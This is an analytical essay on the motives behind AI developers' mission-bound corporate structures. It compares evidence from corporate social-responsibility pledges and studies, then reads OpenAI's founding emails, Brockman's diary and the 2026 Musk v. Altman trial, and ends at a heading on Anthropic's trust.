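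A fact helps to tell the two founders apart only if it is more likely to be true of one than of the other. Suppose 90 percent of sincere founders would sign such a charter, and so would 80 percent of calculating ones. Someone who thought the two kinds equally common should then put the chance that a founder who signs is sincere at

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53 percent.

He has learned almost nothing. But suppose he also finds out that the founder privately asked the lawyers to make the charter harder to change. If 60 percent of sincere founders would do that and only 10 percent of calculating founders would, his estimate of the probability that the founder is sincere should rise to about 87 percent.

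### What each explanation predicts

The explanations make different predictions about how hard the structure is to undo, whether the company publishes its terms, and whether the founders privately wanted it. They also differ on whether it lasts once the company has won over the people it was meant to persuade, and whether the people who hold its powers will use them when that requires a sacrifice.

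| Explanation | Hard to undo? | Published? | Sought in private? | Kept once the audience is won? | Used at a cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-binding | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes, even if the founders change their minds | Yes |
| Signaling to researchers | Yes, where recruits can see it | Yes | No | While the company needs recruits who care | Yes, if staff would notice |
| Winning donors' trust | Yes, for the ban on payouts | Yes, at least to donors | No | No, once investors replace donors | Rarely |
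| Reassuring officials | Enough to impress them | Yes | No | While a strict law is a threat | Only under scrutiny |
| Legal room for directors | No | Only as far as the law requires | Yes, with lawyers | While shareholders might sue | Sometimes |
| Governance-washing | No | Yes, prominently | No | While it costs little | No |

The self-binding and signaling explanations differ most in what they predict about secrecy. Suppose a founder secretly gives outside directors a veto over dangerous products. This makes sense if he wants to restrain himself, because the veto works even if the public never hears of it, but it won't help him recruit. A founder who is signaling to applicants wants strict terms in the documents they will read, and may leave loopholes elsewhere. Publishing the terms isn't evidence against self-binding, however, because the threat of public embarrassment can also hold a founder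 to his word.

The column on survival is easy to misread, because an attempt to escape the structure isn't evidence that the founder was insincere at the start. A founder who binds himself expects to want to escape one day, and the self-binding explanation predicts that the attempt will be slow, expensive or unsuccessful. The donor explanation more clearly predicts that a laboratory will drop the structure once it finds investors, since it no longer needs gifts and can't be made to return the old ones. A company always needs to recruit, so it may keep the structure as a signal for decades even if none of its leaders believe in it.

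Directors who want more legal freedom have little reason to make the structure permanent, since that would restrict them. They also have easier ways to get that freedom. Weiss points out that a startup's investors can promise in advance not to sue, and that such lawsuits are rare in Silicon Valley anyway. Founders who accept something much more burdensome probably have another reason as well.

The donor explanation predicts few costly uses of power, because donors rely mostly on a ban that works without anyone having to make a brave decision. The governance-washing explanation predicts none. If outside directors block a product that would have earned $1 billion, the structure was not just for show, although the founders may never have expected anyone to use that power.

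The table has one serious gap, which follows from Elster's point about constitutions. It has no row for founders who want to bind only their investors and successors. These founders would match the self-binding row almost perfectly, except that they would keep the power to free themselves, for example by controlling the votes needed to change the rules.

### The Business Roundtable's promise

Economists and legal scholars have tried to work out the motives behind other corporate promises, where they have far more companies to study. In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, published a statement in which 181 signatories committed to deliver value to workers, customers, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. Newspapers treated it as a historic change, while skeptics called it public relations.

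Bebchuk and Tallarita (2020), in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, reasoned that a board normally votes on any major change of direction, so they asked 173 of the companies to say who had approved the decision to sign. Of the 48 that answered, 47 named the chief executive and one the board. The response rate was low, but a company whose board had voted would have had good reason to say so.

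The Roundtable's president replied that most signatories had nothing to ask their boards because they believed they already ran their companies this way. Morrison (2020), in *BRT Statement of Corporate Purpose*, made the same argument on behalf of an association of corporate secretaries. Bebchuk and Tallarita took these replies as a concession that nobody had planned to change. That is fair, and the survey is good evidence about what the signatories expected to do. But it is poor evidence of whether they were sincere, because a chief executive who already treats his workers well and one who never intends to would both skip the board vote.

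In a larger study, *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022) compared what the companies promised with what they wrote in documents that had legal consequences. They collected more than 600 documents from 128 signatory companies over the two years after the statement and tested whether these fit a "Commitment" hypothesis or a "PR" hypothesis. The companies opposed all of the more than 40 shareholder proposals that asked how they would carry out the statement, and most said outright that signing had not required any change. Most of the annual documents that companies sent to shareholders before votes did not mention the statement. Directors' pay remained tied to the share price, with no bonus for treating other stakeholders well.

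These results favor the PR hypothesis, but Delaware law may also explain them. About 70 percent of the American public companies that signed had incorporated in Delaware, where directors of an ordinary corporation ultimately have to serve shareholders. The companies' lawyers might have insisted on shareholder-friendly language whatever the chief executive believed. That explanation doesn't apply to an AI developer that becomes a public benefit corporation.

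### Did the signatories behave differently?

Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023), in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, tested the reply that signatories were already treating people well. They compared 141 signatories with 3,961 other public companies, weighted to resemble the signatories as a group in size, profitability, growth and debt. They looked up which companies federal agencies had penalized in 2018, before the statement, and in 2020, after it.

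Signatories were 21.2 percentage points more likely than their peers to have broken a federal rule. The gap was 14.3 points for labor violations and 10.8 points for environmental ones, and it did not shrink after they signed. Raghunandan and Rajgopal suspect that some companies signed to distract regulators from their records. They couldn't test that directly, but signatories also spent more on lobbying.

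Dammann and Lawrence (2024), in *CEOs’ Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They treated the signature as a credible signal, because a chief executive who signs and then mistreats workers risks looking like a liar. Companies whose chief executives signed were rated higher than other companies for their treatment of employees, communities and the environment in both 2019 and 2021. They were also 1.8 to 1.9 percentage points more likely to leave Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

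Much of the disagreement comes from how the two studies measured good behavior. Raghunandan and Rajgopal also found that rating agencies scored the signatories well, but they argue that such ratings mostly reward companies for publishing a lot about themselves. Publishing more is less likely to help a company avoid a government penalty. Leaving Russia was a sacrifice for some companies, so it is a better test than a rating. But Dammann and Lawrence controlled for size, finances and industry, not for how much business each company had in Russia, and a company with none could not leave.

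The same problem affects AI developers. Judging them by the number of safety documents they publish would probably favor the company with the most writers. Decisions that cost money are a much better measure, although outsiders see fewer of them.

### Promises that follow an audience

If companies make a promise mainly for an audience, they would tend to make it when the audience grows and lose interest when it shrinks. Investment funds offer a good test. The Principles for Responsible Investment, a pledge launched with United Nations support in 2006, commits signatories to consider environmental, social and governance issues when they invest. Signatories pay a small annual fee, and the organization that runs the pledge expelled none of them before 2020.

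Kim and Yoon (2021), in *Analyzing Active Managers' Commitment to ESG*, studied American mutual funds whose managers choose their own stocks. After signing the UN Principles for Responsible Investment, funds attracted extra money equal to 4.9 percent of their assets in each of the next six quarters. At that rate, a $1 billion fund would take in roughly $330 million more in a year and a half. But the companies in the funds' portfolios did not, on average, have better environmental or social ratings than before, and the funds did not sell the worst performers or buy the best ones. Kim and Yoon acknowledge that they couldn't see what fund managers told companies in private.

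*Do Responsible Investors Invest Responsibly?* (Gibson Brandon, Glossner and colleagues, 2022) found that investors outside the United States who had signed the pledge held portfolios rated 13 percent of a standard deviation above those of other investors. If the ratings follow a bell curve, this modest difference would move an average investor from the 50th percentile to the 55th. American signatories' portfolios were rated no better than those of American investors who had not signed. The American signatories that reported doing nothing to carry out the pledge had considerably worse ratings, and they tended to have poor recent returns, to serve the general public and to have signed late.

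American funds attracted more money after signing, while funds elsewhere saw no similar gain. The pledge therefore changed portfolios least in the country where signing attracted the most money. This fits governance-washing well, but Gibson Brandon and colleagues also found support for a more innocent explanation. American fund managers were unsure whether the law let them consider anything except returns. British managers had the same worry until 2013, when the Law Commission, an official body that reviews the law, said they could consider environmental and social issues. After that, British signatories improved their portfolios compared with British investors who had not signed.

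Some of them had apparently meant their promise but been afraid to keep it. This is the best evidence from outside AI that legal freedom can matter, although it comes from one ruling in one country. It also suggests a test for AI developers. If a board wanted a public purpose in the charter for legal protection, we would expect it to make more expensive safety decisions after gaining that protection than before.

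Late signing does not reliably indicate a worse record. Among American funds, late signatories of the investment pledge were the worst performers. But Raghunandan and Rajgopal found that the Business Roundtable's original signatories had worse records than their peers, while 59 companies that signed later were about average. They expected this because the original signatories took a bigger risk and so must have had a stronger reason to sign. Little can therefore be concluded from xAI adopting its benefit status after OpenAI and Anthropic had adopted their structures.

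### What benefit corporations have in common

Studies of public benefit corporations (PBCs) come closest to the AI cases because these companies changed their charters instead of signing a statement. Chen and Mezzanotti (2026) identified every PBC that registered in Delaware through 2024, more than 6,000, in *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy*. Within three years of founding, 11.2 percent had raised venture capital, compared with 5.6 percent of Delaware startups generally.

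Chen and Mezzanotti then looked at states that had barred public pension funds from considering anything but financial returns. Pension money helps to finance venture funds, so these policies reduced investors' interest in a public mission without changing how the PBC form affects a company's directors. Venture investment in local PBCs fell, and so did the number of new ones. Founders who wanted only to bind themselves or avoid lawsuits would have had no reason to respond to pension rules, so at least some founders must have had investors in mind.

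The timing of conversions complicates the explanation that founders adopt the form to attract investors. Among companies that became public benefit corporations after their founding and also raised venture capital, nearly 80 percent converted after the first investment. Founders who were using the form to attract their first investor would have converted earlier. Venture investors can usually veto such a change, so they must at least have tolerated it, and some may have asked for it.

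Chen and Mezzanotti also reject the idea that the form is window-dressing, because venture-backed PBCs do at least as well as similar companies when their investors sell. That is good evidence that PBCs are sound businesses, but weak evidence that they keep their promises, because a company can make its investors rich while completely ignoring its public benefit.

Arikan and Tosun (2023), in *Signaling Authentic Corporate Social Responsibility and Financial Performance*, studied British companies from 2006 to 2019 that earned a "B Corp" certificate, which the nonprofit B Lab awards for good social and environmental conduct. After certification, privately owned companies became less profitable than similar uncertified companies. Certification apparently cost them money, which makes it less likely that they sought it purely for publicity, though some owners may have misjudged its effect on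 sales.

None of these studies measured how hard the founders had made it to back out. *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024) explains that a Delaware PBC can become an ordinary corporation again through a simple charter amendment. Even without an amendment, investors can press it to give up its social goals. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon ask what the form is still worth now that shareholders can leave it more easily. A company can make leaving harder by adding stricter terms to its charter, and whether it does so should show if its founders want to bind themselves or just want the label.

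Dammann (2024), in *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, checked how many public benefit corporations (PBCs) have provisions to protect their mission. He found 19 PBCs that had ever traded on a stock exchange, excluding shell companies, and matched each with 20 ordinary corporations of similar size. Some of the PBCs had several such provisions, some had none, and most were in between. Companies whose law firms had more experience with the form were more likely to have them. A weak charter may therefore result from a lawyer's inexperience rather than a founder's cynicism. That explanation doesn't apply to Anthropic, whose lawyers knew the form well.

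### Three companies are a very small sample

Only three leading AI developers have adopted a mission-bound structure, and a fourth, DeepMind, tried to. That is too few for the kind of comparison Raghunandan and Rajgopal made between 141 signatories and thousands of peers. If each of the three adopters had an even chance of matching a prediction by luck, all three would match it one time in eight. There is also no good comparison group, because no ordinary company in 2015 was similar enough to OpenAI to show what OpenAI would have done as a startup.

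Each company also had several founders, who may have wanted different things, so its structure may not match any single row of the table. In that case, it is more useful to look for features that an explanation can't account for. For example, recruiting can't explain a strict term that applicants never heard about, and a sincere wish for restraint can't easily explain a loophole that only the founders can use.

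If a founder leaves and a successor abandons the structure, that decision is evidence of the successor's motives, not the founder's. The best comparisons are of one person's decisions over time, to see whether they still accepted the restriction after it began to work against their interests.

But even the same person may have learned in the meantime that the danger was smaller than he thought. When he changed his mind can help separate learning from temptation. Learning is a plausible explanation if the change followed a series of reassuring experiments, but temptation is more likely if it came the week an investor offered $10 billion, especially if he had no new evidence about the danger.

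AI developers are easier to study in one way, because lawsuits have made public many private messages between OpenAI's founders, including some from before the company existed. Bebchuk and Tallarita had to write to public relations offices, which might not reply.

### Which evidence deserves the most weight

Evidence about motives is strongest when a person had little reason to pretend or a lot to lose by pretending. By that standard, the main kinds of evidence rank roughly as follows.

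1. Costly acts, such as giving up money, control or a profitable product when an easier choice was available.
2. Private statements from before any dispute, especially to people who already knew the speaker well.
3. Charters and contracts, including the terms that companies did not advertise.
4. Securities filings and formal replies to regulators.
5. Testimony and legal arguments in a lawsuit about the structure.
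6. Press releases, job advertisements and speeches.

Sacrifices and private statements are almost equally good evidence of a founder's motives, and each makes up for a weakness in the other. A founder who turns down shares in his own company may be modest, or he may expect to gain more from the reputation. His private messages can explain what he was thinking, but they may be insincere, because founders also have to persuade one another. Someone who wants control of a company may tell his partners that he is worried about humanity. A private statement is most convincing when the writer later gives something up to act on it.

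The public messages are also a biased sample, because each side in a lawsuit publishes the ones that help its case. An email from one side's own files therefore deserves more weight if it damages that side than if it flatters it.

Charters and contracts reliably show what the founders agreed to, but they are much weaker evidence of why they agreed to it. Securities filings have an advantage because investors can sue over false statements in them. But lawyers write the filings to prevent such lawsuits, so a company that lists its mission as a risk to shareholders may be sincere about the mission or may only be trying to avoid a lawsuit.

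Testimony doesn't rank higher, even though witnesses swear to tell the truth and face hostile questions, because they are usually describing events from years earlier and know which version of their motives would win the case. An oath doesn't prevent mistakes about simple facts, either. Musk's verified complaint, for example, misstated xAI's legal status. Testimony is much more useful when a witness admits something that hurts his own side.

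Press releases come last because a sincere founder and a calculating one would publish nearly the same announcement. They are still good evidence of how a company wanted to present itself, and they become more useful when they conflict with what its leaders wrote privately at the time.

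## What OpenAI's founders wrote in private

OpenAI's founders argued for years about its legal form in emails and text messages, and Greg Brockman also wrote about it in a diary. Much of this writing became public through the lawsuit Elon Musk filed against OpenAI in August 2024. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* compiles the emails from court filings and OpenAI's own posts. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) lists the exhibits released in the first days of the trial.

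### A nonprofit with startup pay

Sam Altman, then president of the startup incubator Y Combinator, emailed Musk on May 25, 2015. He thought nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world "via some sort of nonprofit," while the staff would get "startup-like compensation if it works." Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation.

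In this first proposal, the nonprofit was a response to Google rather than a way to attract researchers. Altman hoped to hire many of the top 50 people in the field, but he expected to attract them with money.

Altman sent Musk a fuller plan on June 24. A foundation would own the technology, and a board of five would decide how to use it when the right use wasn't obvious. Altman proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz as its members. The researchers would receive shares in Y Combinator, so their gains would be "uncorrelated to what they build." Altman thought that whoever ran the laboratory probably shouldn't sit on the board. Musk answered, "Agree on all."

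The founders came as close to binding themselves here as almost anywhere in their correspondence. A researcher who owned a small stake in each of hundreds of other startups would gain almost nothing by rushing out a dangerous model, and the head of the lab would answer to a board he didn't belong to. By March 2019 both safeguards were gone, because staff could earn shares in OpenAI's own business and Altman was both its chief executive and a director of the nonprofit.

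That October, according to The Verge, Altman proposed a safety board that would hold a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous, with himself and Musk as its first members. Musk called governance critical because he didn't want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. On November 20, Altman told him that the bylaws would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that could endanger humanity.

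Musk had not settled on a structure for OpenAI, and he favored different ones in two emails from the same month. In one, he replied that the plan to combine a nonprofit salary with Y Combinator stock "muddies the alignment of incentives," and that it was probably better to have "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit," meaning an ordinary company beside a charity. OpenAI (2024) cites this email in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* to show that he questioned the nonprofit from the start. In the other email, Musk favored an "independent, pure play 501c3," an American charity that would keep any surplus in its reserves. He suggested naming it Freemind, as the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach."

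### Selling the structure to researchers

The founders began to treat the nonprofit as a way to attract talent when they had to announce it. On November 22 Brockman told Musk that the announcement should appeal to researchers, or at least to the ones they wanted to hire. Musk also wanted the general public to root for OpenAI. But on December 8 he wrote to Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent." In his draft, Musk admitted that the pay was low and hoped that "the goal and the structure" would matter most to the best people in the field. Altman kept that passage in his own draft.

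This is the signaling explanation in the founders' own words, although they were discussing how to present a structure they had already chosen. They also didn't rely on the signal alone. On December 11, the day of the launch, Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make massive counteroffers to everyone, and suggested raising each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Brockman later reported that OpenAI had added $100,000 to the founding team's original offers of $175,000 and asked them to promise to ignore all counteroffers. Google was then paying Ian Goodfellow, a researcher OpenAI hoped to hire, $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock a year. OpenAI's recruits were still giving up money, but less than the announcement suggested.

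Demis Hassabis of DeepMind wrote to Musk that publishing AI research freely could be dangerous, and Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders. Ilya Sutskever replied on January 2, 2016, that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science." He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short run, and possibly the medium run, "for recruitment purposes," and Musk answered, "Yup."

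The exchange shows that Sutskever and Musk were willing to follow a principle partly because it helped with hiring, but not that they planned to deceive recruits about it. In March 2016 Brockman drafted an answer for a Wired fact-checker, which Musk approved, saying that OpenAI might later hold back dangerous technology. The answer did not mention recruitment. Sutskever's email was about publishing research, which a for-profit company can also do, so it is not direct evidence of why the founders chose a charity.

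### The fight over a for-profit company

Musk was the first to express regret about the nonprofit. In December 2016 he told colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that the nonprofit structure "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move," because OpenAI lacked urgency and DeepMind was moving very fast. On July 12, 2017, Sutskever wrote to Musk and Brockman that OpenAI needed to grow from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible, and from 55 employees to 200 by January 2020.

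The next day Brockman texted Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison to OpenAI, that Musk thought the nonprofit had been right early on but might not be anymore. Brockman added that he and Sutskever agreed. On July 21 Brockman proposed to Musk that OpenAI become a for-profit developer of AI and hardware in 2018 and later a government project. On August 11 OpenAI's software beat some of the best players of the video game Dota 2, and Musk called the win "the triggering event" for the next step.

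The founders wanted more money and speed. In these messages, none of them complains that the nonprofit had stopped anyone from doing something reckless. They soon fell out over who would control the new company.

On August 28, Zilis told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever could accept his control for two or three years but insisted on an "ironclad agreement" that no one person would have absolute control of AGI. Musk found this "very annoying" and told her to encourage them to start their own company. He was already using money as leverage, having told his money manager, Jared Birchall, to keep holding back his quarterly $5 million donation.

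In September Brockman and Sutskever drafted an ownership table that gave Musk 51.2 percent of the shares and each of the other three founders about 11 percent. On September 13 Musk wrote to Sutskever that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company," though he expected this to change quickly as the board grew. With 16 directors he would have 25 percent of the influence, the least he was comfortable with. Two days later Birchall registered Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc., a public benefit corporation, for Musk.

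Notes of a call that month record why some of the founders liked this legal form, which they called a "B-corp." Sutskever thought an ordinary company beside the nonprofit would be "not beholden" to anything, and he preferred a new company bound to the mission. Musk agreed and said he had never heard of a B-corp until Altman mentioned it. So in 2017 the founders mostly wanted to replace one mission-bound structure with another. Musk's later proposal to merge OpenAI into Tesla, an ordinary company, would have been a much bigger departure from that kind of structure.

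On September 20, Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts," which he and Brockman had both signed. They wrote that Musk's terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI." Musk had told them he didn't want such control, but they had watched him negotiate for it and feared he would keep it "despite current intent to the contrary." They argued that OpenAI existed partly to prevent Hassabis from becoming an AI dictator, so it made no sense to create a structure in which Musk could become one.

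They had doubts about Altman too. They didn't understand why he wanted so badly to be chief executive, and they asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They also admitted that they had let the prospect of financial return in two or three years drive their decisions, and that they had not pressed Musk about control because they thought their shares were good enough.

That confession is the best evidence that any of OpenAI's founders saw the temptation in himself as well as in others. The rest of the email fits Elster's later account of constitutions, in which people mostly try to bind someone else. Brockman and Sutskever said they would give up shares and personal control and make themselves easy to fire to work with Musk. But they would not give him permanent control, even though he was OpenAI's largest donor and they risked losing him.

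Musk replied nine minutes later that he would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to staying. Altman wrote the next morning, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

Altman may have meant it, but he also had financial reasons to write it. On September 22 Zilis told Musk that, according to Altman, Holden Karnofsky was irked by the move toward profit and had possibly offered more money if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Karnofsky had just arranged Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant. Altman mentioned $100 million, though nothing was firm. OpenAI had one large donor who had threatened to leave and another who might pay it to remain a charity. Donations better explain why the nonprofit survived the autumn of 2017 than why the founders created it.

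### Brockman's diary

Almost all the surviving emails about OpenAI's structure went to Musk or to someone who reported to him. His co-founders wanted his money, so they had a reason to sound principled. Brockman did not write his diary for Musk, whose lawyers later obtained it in discovery, when each side in a lawsuit must hand over relevant documents.

In September 2017, Brockman wrote in his diary that this was "the only chance we have to get out from Elon," according to the judge's January 2026 order published by FindLaw. He asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He thought that accepting Musk's terms would destroy "our ability to choose" and "the economics." The email to Musk also raised both concerns, with a warning about a dictatorship and an admission of thinking about money.

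The most disputed entry is from November 6, 2017. After breakfast with Sutskever, Brockman wrote that "we truly want the b-corp." About six weeks earlier, he had told Musk through Zilis that he would like to continue with the nonprofit. He then considered what to tell Musk now:

- He could not say "that we are committed to the non-profit."
- If they were running a B-corp three months later, "then it was a lie."
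- Musk would "correctly" say that they hadn't been honest with him about still wanting a for-profit company without him.
- It would be wrong to "steal the non-profit from him," and converting it without him would be "pretty morally bankrupt."

Musk's lawyers read these lines as private admissions that OpenAI's founders were deceiving a donor. One of the lawyers, Marc Toberoff, told Bloomberg Government that OpenAI's leaders had made "knowingly false assurances" to enrich themselves. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) quotes longer passages and presents them as Brockman deciding whether to accept Musk's terms. Musk wanted his co-founders to commit to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats, promising not to quit for some time and agreeing not to recruit one another's staff. Brockman concluded that a promise he might break would be a lie, and OpenAI says he never made it.

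The fuller text supports OpenAI on this point. Right after the sentence about a lie, Brockman drafted what he could truthfully say: that they had concerns and wanted to see how much money they could raise. The Next Web reported that he had called the nonprofit mission "a lie," but left out his "if." The sentence about Musk's "story" is harder to explain away, because Brockman plainly knew that Musk had an incomplete idea of what he wanted.

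A few days later, under the heading "our plan," he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions" and that maybe they should "flip to a for profit." The judge's order quotes these words, and they are good evidence that he hoped to get rich. But he wrote them while thinking about how to leave the nonprofit he had helped found almost two years earlier. He probably wasn't seeking billions in 2015, since a charity would have been an unlikely way to make them.

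The diary is also only Brockman's account of what he, Sutskever and Altman wanted. In the longer notes, Sutskever said his preferences were "not set in stone" and that he could be happy in a nonprofit, while Altman cared most that the other two were motivated and was willing to work out a B-corp if they wouldn't be happy otherwise. Brockman's "we" after breakfast meant himself and Sutskever, so it cannot establish what Altman wanted, let alone what all the founders had intended in 2015.

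### From moral high ground to capped profit

In January 2018 the founders considered raising money by selling a digital currency to the public. Altman told Musk on January 21 that some of OpenAI's safety team had many concerns about it. By January 31 Musk had turned against the idea too, because he thought it would cost OpenAI its credibility. He wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google."

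Brockman answered that night with a long plan. He wrote that OpenAI's "biggest tool is the moral high ground" and that to keep it, they should try their best to "remain a non-profit." They should also put more work into safety and be willing to lose a race rather than destroy the world. He wanted OpenAI to give governments advice they could trust, since he often heard that officials mistrusted advice from certain companies. He added that investors were much more eager than donors and that Altman was working on a new way to raise money.

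Brockman's email to Musk is the clearest private evidence that a founder valued the nonprofit partly for its effect on officials, though he wrote it two years after the founding. He called the moral high ground a tool, though he may also have believed everything he said about safety. In November he had written that he wanted a B-corp, but in this email he promised to try to avoid one. He also told Musk that Altman was working on an alternative, so he wasn't hiding it.

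Musk left the board on February 20, 2018. On March 25, Zilis told him that Altman was considering raising money from four or five large companies, with returns capped at 50 times what they invested. She said the companies seemed willing to invest "just for access reasons." This supports Weiss's doubt that a cap would weaken large technology companies' motives.

Altman sent Musk a draft of the OpenAI Charter on April 2, and Musk replied, "Sounds fine." On August 31 Altman sent him the terms of the new company and said he would probably take no shares. He liked being "completely unconflicted," though he might want some shares if OpenAI turned out to be building something valuable other than AGI. Turning down shares was a sacrifice, and the reason Altman gave in private fits self-binding well. But he was writing to a donor who had complained about funding a startup, and Brockman and Sutskever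 had raised doubts about him over power rather than money.

When Zilis forwarded the terms, Birchall called them a "pretty plain vanilla for-profit structure" and wondered how they fit the story of a "noble cause for humanity." His question was fair, but the structure was unusual, since ordinary startups don't cap profits or warn investors to think of their money as a donation.

On December 26 Musk told his former partners that even several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." The following March 6, Altman sent him a draft announcement of the capped-profit company, in which OpenAI said it had considered becoming a for-profit but was "afraid that doing so would mean giving up our mission." Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a stake in the company, and those directors could not vote where investors' interests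 might conflict with the mission. Five days later, Musk asked only that Altman make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the company.

OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, twice the figure Altman had discussed a year earlier. According to the judge's order, investors' returns had to total "north of $250 billion" before the nonprofit shared in what remained. The founders had apparently looked for a structure that kept the company bound to its mission and still attracted billions of dollars, and they gave up a good deal of the charity's possible income to get it.

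Altman later wanted to reduce the nonprofit's control as well. In February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT's release, he shared restructuring plans with Microsoft. One objective was to remove the nonprofit "from formal control" to reduce the legal risk of a charity benefiting private people. The December 2024 proposal was therefore not a sudden response to ChatGPT's success.

### The trial

Musk's case went to trial in Oakland on April 27, 2026. He wanted up to $134 billion paid to OpenAI's charity, and Altman and Brockman removed. Fortune (2026) reported that Judge Gonzalez Rogers had agreed days earlier to his request to cut the case from 26 claims to two. The fraud claims did not go to the jury.

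Musk's lawyer Steven Molo told the jurors that the defendants "stole a charity." Musk, the first witness, testified that he had given OpenAI $38 million of "essentially free funding" and that it had used the money to create an $800 billion company (Legum, 2026, *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*). OpenAI answered that Musk had agreed in 2017 to a for-profit company and left because he couldn't control it.

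Brockman testified on May 4 that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion. Molo asked him about the diary's line on reaching $1 billion, and why he hadn't given most of the money to the nonprofit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, thought Brockman hurt himself by correcting the lawyers' wording, because it didn't help him recover from journal entries that made him look unreliable. OpenAI had no major product in 2017, and Brockman could not have known then what his shares would be worth, even though his fortune now makes that year's entry look like a plan that worked.

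On May 18, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. They served only as advisers, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted their finding the same day, OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. According to Chakraborty's *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits*, the jurors found that the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for suing, barred the claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. As the verdict form instructed, they then skipped all the other questions, including whether Altman, Brockman or OpenAI had done anything wrong and OpenAI's defense that Musk's own conduct should disqualify him.

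### Why the verdict doesn't settle the motive

A jury deciding whether a claim is too old considers when the plaintiff knew or should have known enough to sue, so it doesn't need to decide why the defendants acted as they did. The verdict does fit the emails in one respect, since Altman sent Musk the new company's terms six years before the lawsuit and asked for his comments. A founder trying to hide a for-profit company from a donor would not have done that. But the judge noted that no evidence suggested Altman had told Musk about the details of the profit cap or about OpenAI's transfer of nearly all its assets out of the nonprofit.

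A verdict on the remaining questions would not have settled the founders' motives either. The jury would have had to decide whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust, which Gonzalez Rogers had called "a toss-up" when she refused to block the restructuring, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. The fraud claims were more relevant to motive, because a false promise is fraud only if the person making it doesn't intend to keep it. But those claims depended largely on what the founders told Musk in 2017, and the founders could have been sincere in 2015 and dishonest two years later.

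The judge's January order quotes the diary at length but makes no finding about motives. She was deciding whether the case deserved a trial, so she had to read the evidence in the way most favorable to Musk. She wrote that he had insisted throughout the 2017 talks that OpenAI remain a "philanthropic endeavor." Musk's lawyers had quoted only the first half of the remark containing that phrase. In the longer call notes, which OpenAI published the day after the order, Musk asked how to turn the nonprofit into something that was "essentially philanthropic endeavor and is B-corp or C-corp or something."

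OpenAI chose its documents carefully too. Its 2024 posts were full of emails in which Musk demanded money and control, and Brockman's thoughts about becoming a billionaire came out only because a court process required it. Selection matters especially for a diary. Suppose an honest person has a 1 percent chance of writing something damning in any given entry. In 300 entries the chance of at least one such line is

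1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent.

A hostile lawyer will find an embarrassing line in private writing, so its existence is weak evidence about Brockman. What he wrote around it matters much more.

### The messages and the competing explanations

| Motive | Clearest passage | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing one-man control | Brockman and Sutskever to Musk, September 20, 2017 | They would also have kept more control themselves |
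| Limiting their own temptation | Altman to Musk, June 24, 2015 | OpenAI later abandoned the safeguards |
| Recruiting | Musk to Altman, December 8, 2015 | Concerns the announcement of a structure already chosen |
| Keeping donors | Zilis to Musk, September 22, 2017 | A secondhand report of a tentative offer |
| Reassuring officials | Brockman to Musk, January 31, 2018 | Two years after the founding |
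| Freedom from shareholders | Sutskever on a call, September 2017 | Concerns the planned company, not the charity |
| Personal gain | Brockman's diary, September and November 2017 | A reason to leave the nonprofit, not to found it |

Fear of concentrated power is the motive best supported by the founders' private writing. Altman raised it in his first email, Musk repeated it when he wrote about DeepMind, and Brockman and Sutskever raised it about Musk himself when agreeing with him would have been much easier. The founders kept returning to this fear for more than two years, though its object changed from Google to Musk. It better explains why they wanted a structure that no single owner controlled than why they wanted a charity, since a public benefit corporation with widely shared votes might have satisfied them too.

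Recruiting ranks second among the reasons for choosing a nonprofit. It shaped the announcement and the policy of publishing research, and Musk thought it was the whole point of the launch. But Altman had proposed a nonprofit more than six months before the launch without suggesting that it would appeal to researchers.

Musk's sincerity is the hardest to judge. In February 2023, after Altman told him that his public attacks on OpenAI hurt, Musk texted that "the fate of civilization is at stake," according to Fortune (2026). The next month he started a competitor, xAI, which kept its benefit corporation status for only about a year.

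## Anthropic's trust, its stated reasons and its reception

No lawsuit has revealed details of Anthropic's founding as Musk's did for OpenAI's, so outsiders have to infer what its founders wanted from what they published, what they signed, and whom they and their trustees appointed. The founders explained the Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023, and their lawyers published a second account that October. The trust agreement, which would have revealed much more, stayed private for another three years.

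### The reasons Anthropic gave

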